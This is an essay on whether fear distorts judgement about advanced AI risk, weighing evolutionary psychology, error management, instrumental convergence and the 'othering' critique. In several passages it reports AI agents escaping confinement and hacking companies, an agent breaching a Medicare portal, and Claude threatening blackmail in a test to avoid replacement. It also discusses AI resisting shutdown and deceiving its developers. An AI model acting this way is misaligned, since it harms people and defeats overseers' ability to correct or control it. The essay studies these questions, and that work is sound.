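# Does fear of powerful entities distort judgement about the risks of advanced AI?

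## What is the claim, and what would count as distorted judgement?

Many AI researchers, and some heads of AI companies, warn that machines far more capable than people could slip out of human control and might even cause human extinction. Some critics, including some psychologists, reply that these warnings come less from evidence than from an old human fear of powerful, unfamiliar minds. Whether the critics are right is partly a question for psychology, which studies how people judge danger, and partly one for probability theory, which sets the rules that sound judgement must follow. People can also err by fearing AI less than the evidence warrants.

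In November 2026, AI leaders quarrelled over superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly surpasses humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. Each side could easily accuse the other of feeling instead of reasoning. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will hand authority to such systems and in many cases should. According to Mills, they and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reason that once an AI demonstrably cures diseases or prevents disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, perhaps unethical. Supporters draw a comparison with self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less if the statistics favour the machine. Critics saw a slippery slope towards forfeiting free will. Alexandr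 Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected any "handover" of society, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the idea terrible.

Amodei answered the same day. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and distinguished an AI that governs a society, which he opposes, from one that completes a task such as designing a cancer drug. Williams (2026) disputed this in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, arguing that readers can fairly infer support for a handover from Amodei's own writing.

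People on all sides of this debate have accused others of not thinking rationally. Amodei said that rival executives "repeat slogans" about human control without changing their products, as Mills reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accuses AI companies in general of using "applause light terms", phrases that win approval but commit the speaker to nothing. Those who expect a handover to AI may also be relying on feeling. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, told a Harvard audience that people in the industry accept it because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", as reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI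 lab who spoke of humanity's permanent disempowerment with resignation, as if someone else had already settled the matter. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, begins his case against handover with a feeling he had during a presentation whose slides Claude had evidently written.

None of this shows who is right, because neither fear of machine rule nor calm about it determines whether a person's argument is good. Some of the disagreement is also about values rather than risk. Amodei, for example, says that a society should keep its self-determination even where a central authority would decide more efficiently. Someone who holds that view may be wrong about what matters, but that would not mean they had overestimated a probability.

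### The dangers in question

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, limit or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. People choose a handover, but it could also leave them with no remedy if the system later turned out badly. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made this point in *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI statement of 30 November 2026 that calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI, one whose goals fit those of people, may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding.

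An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Permanent human disempowerment could qualify even if everyone lived comfortably. In 2023, hundreds of scientists and technology leaders signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The usual argument for expecting such an outcome, set out briefly in an essay in the Winter 2025 edition of New Humanist, has two parts. The goals of a superintelligence may diverge from human goals, and whatever its goals, it will tend to gather resources and remove obstacles. People could be both a resource and an obstacle. The argument doesn't require the machine to be hostile or to resemble a human conqueror. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a long statement of the case from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,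 likewise argues from what goal-directed systems would do and from the likelihood that developers will give them the wrong goals. A critic who blames fear therefore needs to show either where the argument fails or that fear leads people to believe it more strongly than it deserves.

Judgement is biased when it departs systematically, in either direction, from what the evidence or the rules of probability support. A forecaster has a bias if they keep missing on the same side, since a single miss may be bad luck.

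### Three versions of the claim

In its boldest form, the claim is that fear pushes people's **probability estimates** of catastrophe above what the evidence supports. Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* treats the worries of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk as a cognitive bias left behind by evolution, a wariness of strangers misapplied to machines. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) stands by the judgement that most scenarios of AI doom are "preposterous". Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, has put the chance that AI will extinguish humanity at between one in five and one in three. To show that Alexander's estimate is biased, a critic needs some idea of the figure the evidence does support, and Pinker and Alexander disagree about that figure.

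A different complaint is that fear fixes people's **attention** on a powerful agent and away from duller harms, however likely they think either is. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that AI already does harm, and that constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, blames the AI labs' fixation on a coming "machine god" for aggravating an ordinary security problem, using the case of an OpenAI agent that breached a Medicare portal. But an AI agent breaking into a government health system also looks rather like a small-scale version of what the alarmed were worried about. The complaint also assumes that worrying about one harm leaves people less able to worry about others. Pinker has said as much, writing of humanity's "finite budget of resources, brainpower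 and anxiety" (quoted in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, 2018). This is plausible but needs its own evidence. Some prominent fears also don't centre on an agent. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, is most afraid of a world whose finance, politics and science no human understands any longer.

In the last version of the claim, fear makes people demand more **control** than their own risk estimates justify. An essay in New Humanist raises this concern. It compares some advocates' commitment to preventing disaster to what psychologists call a sacred value, one that a person will not weigh against drawbacks. It also warns that in a panic, legislators could pass hurried laws that outlast the fear. One of its examples is a 2024 proposal for worldwide monitoring of the computing power used to train advanced models. The researchers who proposed it conceded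 that such a system could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes.

It is hard to say when a demand for control is excessive. Suppose a person puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent. With about eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of some 80 million lives, before counting future generations, and reducing it would justify a great deal of inconvenience. A low estimate combined with a strong demand therefore doesn't prove that the person's judgement is distorted. Inconsistency would look suspicious, such as if the same person refused equally burdensome and equally effective measures against a pandemic with the same odds and death toll, or wanted exactly the same measures after cutting the estimate to one in a million. Even then, Amodei's point about self-determination suggests a legitimate explanation, which is that people may want control over AI because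 they value governing themselves, quite apart from safety.

Evidence for one of the three versions is not necessarily evidence for the others, because one can be true of a person when the others are not. For example, someone might have a well-supported estimate of AI risk and still think about nothing else, or greatly exaggerate the risk and ask for no regulation.

### Fear that responds to danger

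Fear is not in itself a sign of error. A hiker who grows nervous on finding fresh bear tracks, and relaxes on learning that the bear is in a cage, has a useful fear because it responds to the danger. *Irrational AI-nxiety* gives the contrasting example of the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon, where people's palms sweat even though they are perfectly safe and know the glass is there. Their fear doesn't match the danger, but their judgement may still be sound, since they could estimate the odds of falling through accurately. Fear distorts judgement only when it changes what a person believes, pays attention to or demands.

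The events of 2026 provide a rough check on whether people's concern about AI responds to evidence. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) lists several: AI agents escaped their confines within OpenAI in May and reached the internet, they began hacking other companies in July, and an agent manipulated people in a similar incident involving Anthropic. A person whose concern rose on this news was responding to events. A person whose concern didn't change might be rigid, or might have expected such incidents and so learned little from them. We can only distinguish the two if we know what the person predicted beforehand.

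A calm view of AI risk must be checked in the same way. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, accuses Pinker of doubting further progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023, even as each new generation of models did what he had doubted. One exchange concerned sums as simple as adding one trophy to two; by the time Alexander wrote, an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. In his letter, Pinker relies on a more general view, that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not at others and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Better models do not refute that view outright, but they make it a weaker reason to expect progress to stop at any particular point.

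### Five marks of distortion

Researchers can't directly observe fear distorting a belief, so they have to rely on outward signs. Five signs would count as evidence of distortion, and some are far easier to test than others.

| Mark of distortion | Example | Can researchers test it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates prove too high against later outcomes | A group gives each of 100 possible AI accidents a 30 per cent chance, and five happen | For near-term events, yes; for extinction, no |
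| Estimates do not move with evidence | A person says 20 per cent before and after years of surprisingly good safety results | Partly, by questioning the same people repeatedly |
| A specific frightening scenario seems likelier than the broader event containing it | "AI kills everyone with a virus" gets 8 per cent, "AI kills everyone" gets 5 | Yes |
| Features irrelevant to danger change the answer | The same system seems riskier once its description includes glowing red eyes | Yes |
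| An equal harm seems worse when an agent causes it | A thousand deaths in a blackout seem worse if an AI caused it on purpose than if a storm did | Yes |

The virus example is a conjunction error, which breaks a rule of probability whatever the truth about AI. Killing everyone with a virus is one way an AI could kill everyone, so the broader event must be at least as probable. Adding detail makes a story more vivid but less likely. If a scenario needs five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance given the steps before it, its overall chance is about 33 per cent. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes a detailed scenario from "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In it, an AI releases a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons in mid-2030, sets them off with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker has long suspected that people judge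 a scenario's likelihood by how readily they can picture it. But the error would be to rate this ending as more likely than extinction by AI in general, not to describe it in detail. Alexander's figures of one in five and one in three refer to the general event.

Fear can distort judgement by responding to features that are irrelevant to risk, but it can be hard to decide which features are irrelevant. Red eyes are an easy case. *Irrational AI-nxiety* suggests that powerful AI unsettles us partly because early humans would have feared the tracks of twenty strangers more than the tracks of one. But twenty strangers can do more damage than one, so fear that grows with capability is, to that extent, sensible. Unfamiliarity is harder to classify. A strange mind may be no more hostile than a known one but harder to predict, which is a fair reason for some extra caution. To test whether an irrelevant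 feature affects judgement, an experimenter has to hold the system's powers and predictability fixed, and participants have to believe that these are the same.

People can judge a blackout caused by an AI to be worse than one caused by a storm without their judgement being distorted. An agent that has caused one blackout may cause another, and unlike a storm, it may learn to get around the repairs. People may also think deliberate killing is morally worse than accidental deaths on the same scale, which is a judgement about wrongdoing and not a miscalculation. An experiment would point to distortion if participants still gave the AI's blackout a higher death toll or a higher probability after being told that both were the same for the two blackouts. That result would bear mainly on the versions of the claim about attention and control.

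We can only partly test whether people's estimates move with evidence, because a rational person's estimate need not move much. But if bad news would raise an estimate, the absence of bad news must lower it. For example, a person might put the risk at 10 per cent, see a 30 per cent chance of a serious AI incident this year, and expect to go up to 17 per cent if one happened. That person must drop to 7 per cent if the year passes quietly, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average today's 10. Someone who raises their estimate after every incident but never lowers it after a quiet year breaks this rule, as does someone who lowers it after every quiet year but never raises it after an incident.

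The remaining test, comparing forecasts with outcomes, would settle the most, but it is hard to apply to extinction. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that people give authority to probabilities of extinction that no data support. Her example is the head of alignment science at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Nobody would be left to check such a forecast after an extinction, and survival would be only weak evidence against it. A forecaster who puts the risk at 10 per cent gives survival a probability of 90 per cent, while one who puts it at 1 per cent gives survival 99 per cent. Someone who initially trusted the two equally should therefore favour the second by only about 52 to 48 if humanity survives. Survival would count heavily only against someone close to certain of doom. The best-known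 claim of that sort, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "If anyone builds it, everyone dies", is conditional, so years in which nobody builds a superintelligence do not test it.

The signs of distorted judgement that researchers can test most cleanly therefore show faulty reasoning, but not whether the final estimate is wrong. A person may commit the conjunction error in an experiment and still, through luck or other evidence, hold a reasonable view of the overall risk. The nearest substitute for scoring forecasts of extinction is to score the same forecasters on shorter-term questions, such as how quickly AI will improve, which forecasting tournaments have begun to do. People must still judge how far skill on those questions carries over to forecasting extinction.

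## Did evolution leave people with a fear of powerful minds that AI sets off?

In *Irrational AI-nxiety* (Quillette, 2017), the evolutionary psychologist Edward Clint argues that it did. He says that before there were courts or laws, people often settled disputes by violence and could gain by taking things by force. Any stranger was a possible threat, and so was any trace of one, since whoever had left an abandoned campsite might still be near. Clint infers that natural selection favoured people who grew wary at small signs of unfamiliar minds, and warier still when the signs suggested a formidable stranger. For example, finding a sophisticated weapon would be scarier than finding a fishing pole.

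Clint has to show that this wariness extends from rival tribes to minds that aren't human, such as AI. His evidence is stories about aliens and ghosts. Storytellers have long imagined aliens who come to abduct, enslave or plunder, which is what people fear from other groups of people. Clint notes that in almost every ghost story, death turns a normal person into a remorseless psychopath with memory and language intact, even though a ghost needs nothing from the living and can't be injured. He concludes that people assume the worst of minds whose motives they don't know. For the same reason, "strong" AI, meaning a machine with general intelligence like a person's, would seem threatening, and more so as its abilities grew.

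Stories about hostile aliens are weak evidence for an evolved fear of powerful minds, because writers have their own reasons to prefer menace. A film about a visitor from space who wants nothing would be dull. People can also enjoy frightening stories without believing them, as Clint does with ghost stories. And wariness of real aliens might be sensible. Quillette's *Plenty of Room for AI-nxiety* (2018), a reply in the same series, accepts the comparison with aliens but draws the opposite lesson. It argues that modern humanity has never had to compete intellectually with outsiders, which is a good reason to be careful about building some.

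Even if Clint is right about the psychology, the fear of AI could still be justified, so his case depends mostly on a separate argument about animals. Pandas and sloths are far cleverer than wasps but much less aggressive. Aggression is a complex mechanism that selection takes thousands or millions of years to build, and he thinks it will not appear in a machine by accident. He expects engineers to give AI whatever temperament they like, much as breeders did with dogs.

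The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar case in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), but they attribute the fear to a mistaken inference, while Clint attributes it to an instinct. Intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain social dominance and so reproduce, and people came to conflate intelligence with dominance. But intelligence no more produces a wish to dominate than horns do. Asian elephants are among the most intelligent species, and the females live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, though the males frequently fight. If humans had descended from elephants, Zador and LeCun suggest, they might associate intelligence with cooperation instead. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI never went through it, so AI's intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

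In *The real reason we're afraid of robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2020), Iris Berent, a psychologist at Northeastern University, traces the fear to what she and others call intuitive dualism. On this account, people deep down treat mind and matter as separate things, even if they know that thought happens in the brain. They expect objects to move only when something pushes them, and agents to move because of what they want and believe. A ball that started rolling by itself would astonish anyone, but nobody is surprised when a person walks to the fridge. A machine that thinks doesn't fit this division, which makes people uncomfortable. They resolve the discomfort by crediting the machine with a mind of its own, and because the mixture of mind and matter frightens them, they take the machine to be menacing. The golem, a clay figure that comes to life and rebels in Jewish legend, frightened people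 in this way centuries before computers.

These accounts lead to different predictions. If Clint is right, a more capable machine should frighten people more. If Berent is right, people should feel uneasy about any artefact that seems to think. She gives the Roomba as an example, though many people are happy to have one at home. If Zador and LeCun are right, learning that AI has no survival instinct should calm people down. Experiments could test these predictions, and researchers have begun to vary how autonomous a machine seems, but none of the three essays reports a test of where fear of AI comes from.

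Berent concedes that her account does not prove a robot rebellion impossible. Her reassurance rested on the weakness of AI in 2020, when Siri, asked for restaurants that were not McDonald's, listed McDonald's restaurants. That reassurance no longer holds, since AI agents broke out of their confines within OpenAI in 2026. Her psychological account could still be true, though perhaps only of some fears. The neurologist who answered Clint in Quillette's *Rational AI-nxiety* (2017) agreed with him about instinctive distrust but still feared AI, arguing that relying on machines erodes memory and concentration.

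### When false alarms are good policy

Clint's story assumes that evolution would favour people who are often afraid when there is no danger. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) sets out a theory of when that happens, called error management theory. A person judging a danger can raise a false alarm or miss a real threat. If one mistake has done much more harm than the other over many generations, selection should favour a tendency to make the less harmful one. Engineers design smoke detectors on this principle, accepting some false alarms from burnt toast in order to catch every fire.

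The theory has a simple threshold at its centre. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Taking precautions is a mistake only if there is no danger, so the expected cost of that mistake is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Doing nothing is a mistake only if the danger is real, with an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Precautions are therefore the better bet when *pM* is larger than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

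*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, it is 1/101, or about 1 per cent. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, point out that the threshold falls fastest at first, as misses start to become more harmful than false alarms. It has already halved to 25 per cent when a miss is three times as harmful, so jumpiness helps a creature even if the dangers it faces aren't very severe.

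Haselton and Nettle consider an animal that sees something long and thin in the grass. They suppose that there are nine sticks for every snake, and that ignoring a snake does up to fifty times as much harm as moving away from a stick. If the harm is fifty times as great, the animal should move even when a stick is more than five times as likely as a snake to look like what it saw. Combined with the nine-to-one ratio, this means moving when the chance of a snake is only about 2 per cent.

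An animal that runs from every rustle in the grass will nearly always be wrong, but it can still be better off than one that never runs. Suppose there are 1,000 rustles, of which 20 are snakes, and a bite does 100 times as much harm as running away for nothing. The animal that always runs is wrong 98 per cent of the time, but its 980 false alarms add up to 980 units of harm, compared with 2,000 units from the 20 bites it would suffer if it never ran.

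None of this requires the runner to believe anything false. Someone who knows that exactly 2 per cent of rustles are snakes should run from all of them, and so would someone who wrongly thinks that the figure is 60 per cent. An observer who saw only the running could not tell the two apart. McKay and Efferson raise this objection to Haselton and Nettle's version of the theory, which counts people as adopting a belief if they behave or reason as if it were true. McKay and Efferson argue that this blurs the difference between cautious behaviour and distorted belief. In principle, the best design is an accurate belief combined with a cautious rule for acting on it. For example, people tend to expect an approaching sound to arrive sooner than it does, and Haselton and Nettle think it is useful to be ready early. But it would be better still to estimate the arrival time correctly and prepare early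 anyway. McKay and Efferson think that evolution would favour distorted beliefs only if accurate ones were unattainable, for example because they would need too much brain circuitry.

Error management theory readily explains why people who worry about AI would want strong precautions against an unlikely catastrophe. It gives much less support to critics' claim that evolution has raised these people's estimates of how likely the catastrophe is. To support that claim, critics need evidence about beliefs.

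There is some evidence that evolution biased people's fears, but it concerns snakes and spiders. In experiments that Haselton and Nettle describe, people saw a series of pictures and received electric shocks. They overestimated how often the shocks came with pictures of snakes and spiders, but not with pictures of flowers, mushrooms or damaged electrical outlets, even though an outlet is much more likely to shock someone. The bias seems to apply to dangers from the distant past. Whether it extends to AI depends on whether people react to AI as they do to snakes or as they do to outlets. If they react as they do to outlets, evolution may have left them too calm about AI.

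Clint would answer that AI belongs with a third ancient danger, other people. Haselton and Nettle report that angry faces hold attention for longer than happy ones, and that darkness strengthens stereotypes of other ethnic groups as violent but has little effect on stereotypes of them as lazy or ignorant. One would expect both findings if people's fear response is tuned to attack. On this account, the fear is also close to othering, the treatment of a group as suspect because it is different. But all of this evidence is about reactions to human beings, and Clint's extension of it to machines is still conjecture.

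The alarm might also be set wrongly for AI, even if AI does trigger it. Stepping back from a stick does almost no harm, whereas holding back a technology that might cure diseases could do a great deal. If missing the danger were only four times as bad as a false alarm, precautions would make sense only if the chance of danger were above 20 per cent. Haselton and Nettle give a milder example of a harmful false alarm: one bout of sickness can put an animal off a harmless food for life. People who think extinction is at stake will reply that a miss would be vastly more than four times as bad, and the rule can't settle how bad each error would be. The alarm's setting also need not be ancient. Fox (2024) proposes that people inherit an ability to adjust how much evidence they demand, based on experience and what their culture tells them. In that case, wariness of AI might owe more to films or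 news reports than to the Stone Age.

### Seeing an agent who isn't there

Agency detection is the tendency to see a purposeful agent behind ambiguous events or signs. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie explained it by the same reasoning about which mistakes do more harm. Someone who finds twigs in an improbably neat pattern does better to suspect that a person arranged them than to walk on, because the person may be a rival and staying alert takes little effort. Guthrie thought that belief in gods might be a by-product of this tendency. The psychologist Justin Barrett gave the idea its best-known name, the hyperactive agency detection device.

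The oldest evidence comes from Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, who in 1944 showed people a film of moving geometric shapes. Viewers found it hard not to describe the shapes as chasing, wanting and escaping. Haselton and Nettle note that children do this by age four, and that a study of Germans and Amazonian Indians found preliminary evidence of the habit across cultures. But people can say a triangle is chasing a circle without believing it, and these studies do not show that the habit evolved as a defence.

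If evolution had left people with such a fear, frightened people should be more likely to perceive agents that aren't there. David Maij, Hein van Schie and Michiel van Elk tested this in *The Boundary Conditions of the Hypersensitive Agency Detection Device* (2019). They frightened volunteers, in some cases with virtual reality, and found that threat generally did not have this effect. People readily see purposes in moving things, but the evidence that danger strengthens this tendency is weak.

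Agency detection is also an awkward fit for AI. Companies now sell systems that carry out tasks on their own, so a person who sees one as an agent isn't imagining an agent where there is none. People are more likely to imagine the wrong kind of agent because they anthropomorphise the system, which means attributing human motives, feelings or character to something that is not human. They might picture it as jealous or vengeful, for example. The main argument for AI risk tries not to rely on anthropomorphism.

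### Danger without a drive to dominate

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources and continued operation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro developed it, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell summed it up as "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". If a robot's only goal is to deliver coffee and it understands that someone may switch it off on the way, it has a reason to prevent that, even if it doesn't fear death. Money, computing power and a better understanding of people would also help it deliver the coffee, as would preventing anyone from changing its goal.

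The instrumental convergence argument is a direct reply to Clint and to Zador and LeCun, who argue that a machine will not inherit a primate's lust for power. Someone who believes in instrumental convergence can accept that claim. The panda example is also weak evidence against the argument, because pandas don't make long-term plans that humans might interrupt. The remaining question is whether advanced AI will pursue goals in the way the argument requires.

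The philosopher Maarten Boudry doubts that AI would resist shutdown to protect its goals. In Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, he argues that this thesis depends on an ambiguity in the word "goal". Evolved creatures have goals wherever they go, and must stay alive to achieve almost any of them. A chess program "wants" to win only in a loose sense, and has never resisted being unplugged, even one move before checkmate. Boudry says developers should give AI goals that apply only while it is running and that further instructions can always override. They might also reduce its reward to zero if it resists shutdown. In his view, people find the thesis convincing because they assume the machine is like them.

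A chess program makes no attempt to avoid being unplugged because it represents only the board. The example is therefore less reassuring about systems that understand their own situation, which are the ones the argument concerns. Boudry accepts elsewhere that developers have strong incentives to build such systems. His advice about conditional goals describes what engineers ought to make, but much of the worry is that training may produce something they did not intend.

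Boudry also discusses a test in which Claude played an email agent at a fictional company. It came across an executive's plan to replace it and evidence of his affair, and threatened to expose him. Boudry reads this as role-play by a system trained on human stories, in a scenario that pointed heavily towards blackmail. That may well be right, and if so the test is poor evidence of a lasting wish to survive. But Boudry grants that role-play which works just like deception is reason enough to keep such agents away from people's email and bank accounts.

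Boudry also quotes a joke by Steven Pinker, who wrote that we already know of an advanced intelligence that evolved without the urge to conquer: "They're called women." Boudry adds in a footnote that women still have an instinct for self-preservation and will not let anyone tamper with their life goals. The footnote concedes a lot, because the argument from instrumental convergence requires only that agents protect themselves and their goals, not that they want to conquer.

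Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, raises a deeper doubt in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She asks how goal-directed a system has to be before the argument applies. The argument is strongest for a utility maximiser, an agent that always does whatever scores highest on a single measure of how good outcomes are. Such an agent has a use for practically every resource. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could settle for red cubes, but they would compete for energy if either project might fail without enough of it.

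No real system is a perfect maximiser, because the calculations would be impossible. Grace describes a range that runs from a thermostat, through one that also controls the windows, to a system that would build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. What she calls weak pseudo-agents fall in between. They push towards an outcome without looking for every possible way to get it. For example, a household robot might run on a huge set of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could tidy the house reliably without ever planning to improve itself or disable its off switch.

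Buyers might even prefer machines that are not maximisers. If maximisers tend to cause disasters, they will also tend to cause smaller problems that customers will notice. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. So an AI used to make Walmart profitable might behave like a person with that job, making strategic plans and business forecasts but not trying to control everybody's brains. She admits that the market would still supply more agency than is good for society, because some of the damage falls on people other than the buyer.

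Grace described two ways the world might look if she were right, which makes her doubts unusually easy to check. In one, people mostly want systems that turn an input into an output, as image generators do, and few systems pursue goals. That looks less plausible now that companies are selling agents. In the other, agents are everywhere but rarely do anything shocking. The break-outs of 2026 are evidence against that, though they fall well short of showing that the agents involved were maximising anything. Her main point still holds, because nobody has measured how strongly AI is being pushed towards goal-directedness or how much goal-directedness a disaster would require. Believers in instrumental convergence go beyond the evidence if they treat every capable AI as a perfect maximiser. But humans are only pseudo-agents too, as Grace points out, and they are close enough to maximisers "to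 be alarming".

### Would AI evolve selfish drives?

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI will evolve, whereas Zador and LeCun took comfort in the fact that it had not. Natural selection, as the biologist Richard Lewontin defined it, can act on any population, living or not, whose members vary, whose differences affect how well they survive and multiply, and whose offspring resemble them. AI systems meet these conditions, since companies copy and adapt the models that do well and drop the rest. Hendrycks expects competition to drive firms and governments to adopt the most effective agents, and expects those agents to be deceptive and seek power. If he is right, AI would develop the instincts that Clint thought only evolution could produce.

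Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, because dogs vary, pass on their traits and reproduce at very different rates. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because breeders selected for those traits and often killed the dogs that bit. Wild animals are selfish, they argue, because they evolved by blind selection, in which nobody chooses which animals reproduce. AI is a domesticated species as long as people decide which systems to copy and which to discard. Commercial competition need not make AI selfish. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators punish airlines for crashes.

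The reply answers Hendrycks' inference from selection to selfishness, but Boudry and Friederich caution against taking too much comfort from it. Some breeders wanted fighting dogs, and an army could want an AI equivalent. Nuclear engineers know the specific ways a reactor can fail, whereas a general AI might fail in ways no regulator has listed. Developers also understand little of what goes on inside their systems, and Boudry and Friederich compare them to the plant breeders of earlier centuries, who knew nothing of DNA and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

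An AI, unlike a potato, might notice what its developers were selecting for and pretend to have it. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would hide its selfishness only if it was already selfish, so the objection assumes what it should prove. But the argument from instrumental convergence, which they deliberately leave out of their paper, still applies. An AI that didn't start out selfish could have a reason to deceive its developers if it had some goal, perhaps a dull one, that they would remove if they found it. The domestication argument therefore addresses evolved selfishness but not the problem in the coffee robot example.

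Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about the case in which AI systems go feral, as cats and dogs do when they escape human control and choose their own mates. The systems would begin copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money. Blind selection could then take hold, and after enough generations it would favour systems that resist every attempt to switch them off. Selection would require the escaped systems to multiply and their copies to differ, so escape alone would not be enough. Boudry thinks governments should probably ban self-replicating AI for this reason.

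## Is fear of advanced AI a prejudice against what is different?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, thinks much of the fear of advanced AI is prejudice against what is different. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he says people who warn of AI catastrophe are "othering" AI. Groups that treat outsiders this way unite against them and refuse to trade, negotiate or exchange ideas with them the way members do with each other. Most people say they disapprove of treating even animals like this, but Hanson thinks it is becoming respectable to treat AI this way.

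Hanson thinks people fear advanced AI partly because some recoil from the idea of a metal mind, and partly because they fear change, all the more when nobody knows what future AIs will be like. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he also points to an evolved fear of strange and powerful rivals, much as Edward Clint does, and guesses that recent advances triggered it by making human-level AI seem real. He goes further than Clint and argues that this instinct leads people to mistake AIs, which he considers our descendants, for hostile strangers.

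In 2023 Hanson recorded conversations about AI risk with more than a dozen people, including Katja Grace and Zvi Mowshowitz. He then proposed in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* that the best single explanation of their disagreement was how much each person favoured humans over AIs. His evidence is that opinions on separate questions are correlated. People who expect AIs to be selfish and deceptive also tend to expect them to be good at coordinating a revolt, to give less moral weight to AI experiences, and to believe that human nature has a stable core. They tend to credit peace among humans to goodwill, while Hanson credits law and competition. He says these correlations would be puzzling if partiality did not explain them.

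This evidence is weak because Hanson reports his impressions of conversations rather than measurements, and because several of the opinions support one another. For example, if goodwill is what stops people from robbing their neighbours, then an AI without goodwill is more dangerous. A commenter on the post suggested that the real disagreement is over whether AIs will have values at all. On that view, a world of automated factories building cars for nobody would be an empty civilisation rather than a foreign one. The low moral weight given to AI experiences is harder to explain without partiality, since a dangerous being can still suffer.

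Hanson accepts that seeing AIs as different may lead people to treat them as outsiders, as well as the reverse. He also says that being on the autistic spectrum plausibly makes him more tolerant of unusual styles of thought, but that this "doesn't obviously make me wrong". The people he criticises could likewise say that their fear doesn't obviously make them wrong.

### The argument in premises

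The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs the accusation roughly as follows:

1. People who worry about AI risk fear future AIs much more than future humans. They think AIs are likelier to kill everyone, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and likelier to have values that would make the future almost worthless.
2. In fact, AIs are no likelier than future humans to do these things or to have such values.
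3. So the greater fear of AIs is an arbitrary preference for one's own group.

Most people on both sides would agree that those worried about AI fear AIs more than future humans. Whether that is prejudice depends largely on whether AIs really are more dangerous. If they are, the extra fear isn't arbitrary. If they aren't, the worried may still have made an honest mistake about a hard question, so Hanson would need evidence like his correlations to show that they are prejudiced.

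Carlsmith points out that some differences warrant fear. If Bob, unlike his neighbours, likes to murder people, they are right to worry about him gaining power and to try to stop him. People have often mistaken harmless differences for murderous ones, which is a reason for caution, but "liberal tolerance has never been a blank check". Every ethical view also involves drawing lines. Someone who thinks it is fine to own a laptop but not a slave needs to name a relevant difference between them.

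Carlsmith also denies that the people most worried about AI are prejudiced against artificial minds. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others like him generally care about the welfare of AIs, at least if AIs can have happy experiences, and don't object to minds that run on silicon. This weakens the charge against the people Hanson mainly has in mind, though it is little evidence about the general public. Carlsmith fears that humanity will treat digital minds horribly, and thinks people who discuss AI risk pay too little attention to the tension between controlling AIs and treating them well.

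### Would AIs behave like people?

Hanson gives reasons for expecting AIs to be no worse than humans. In his Quillette essay on reasonable fears, he argues that companies will build AIs to think and act roughly like people so that the AIs fit into jobs and other social roles that people now fill. He says an AI, like a human employee, might act strangely in an unusual situation or deceive when it could get away with it, and that employers deal with this in people by testing and monitoring them.

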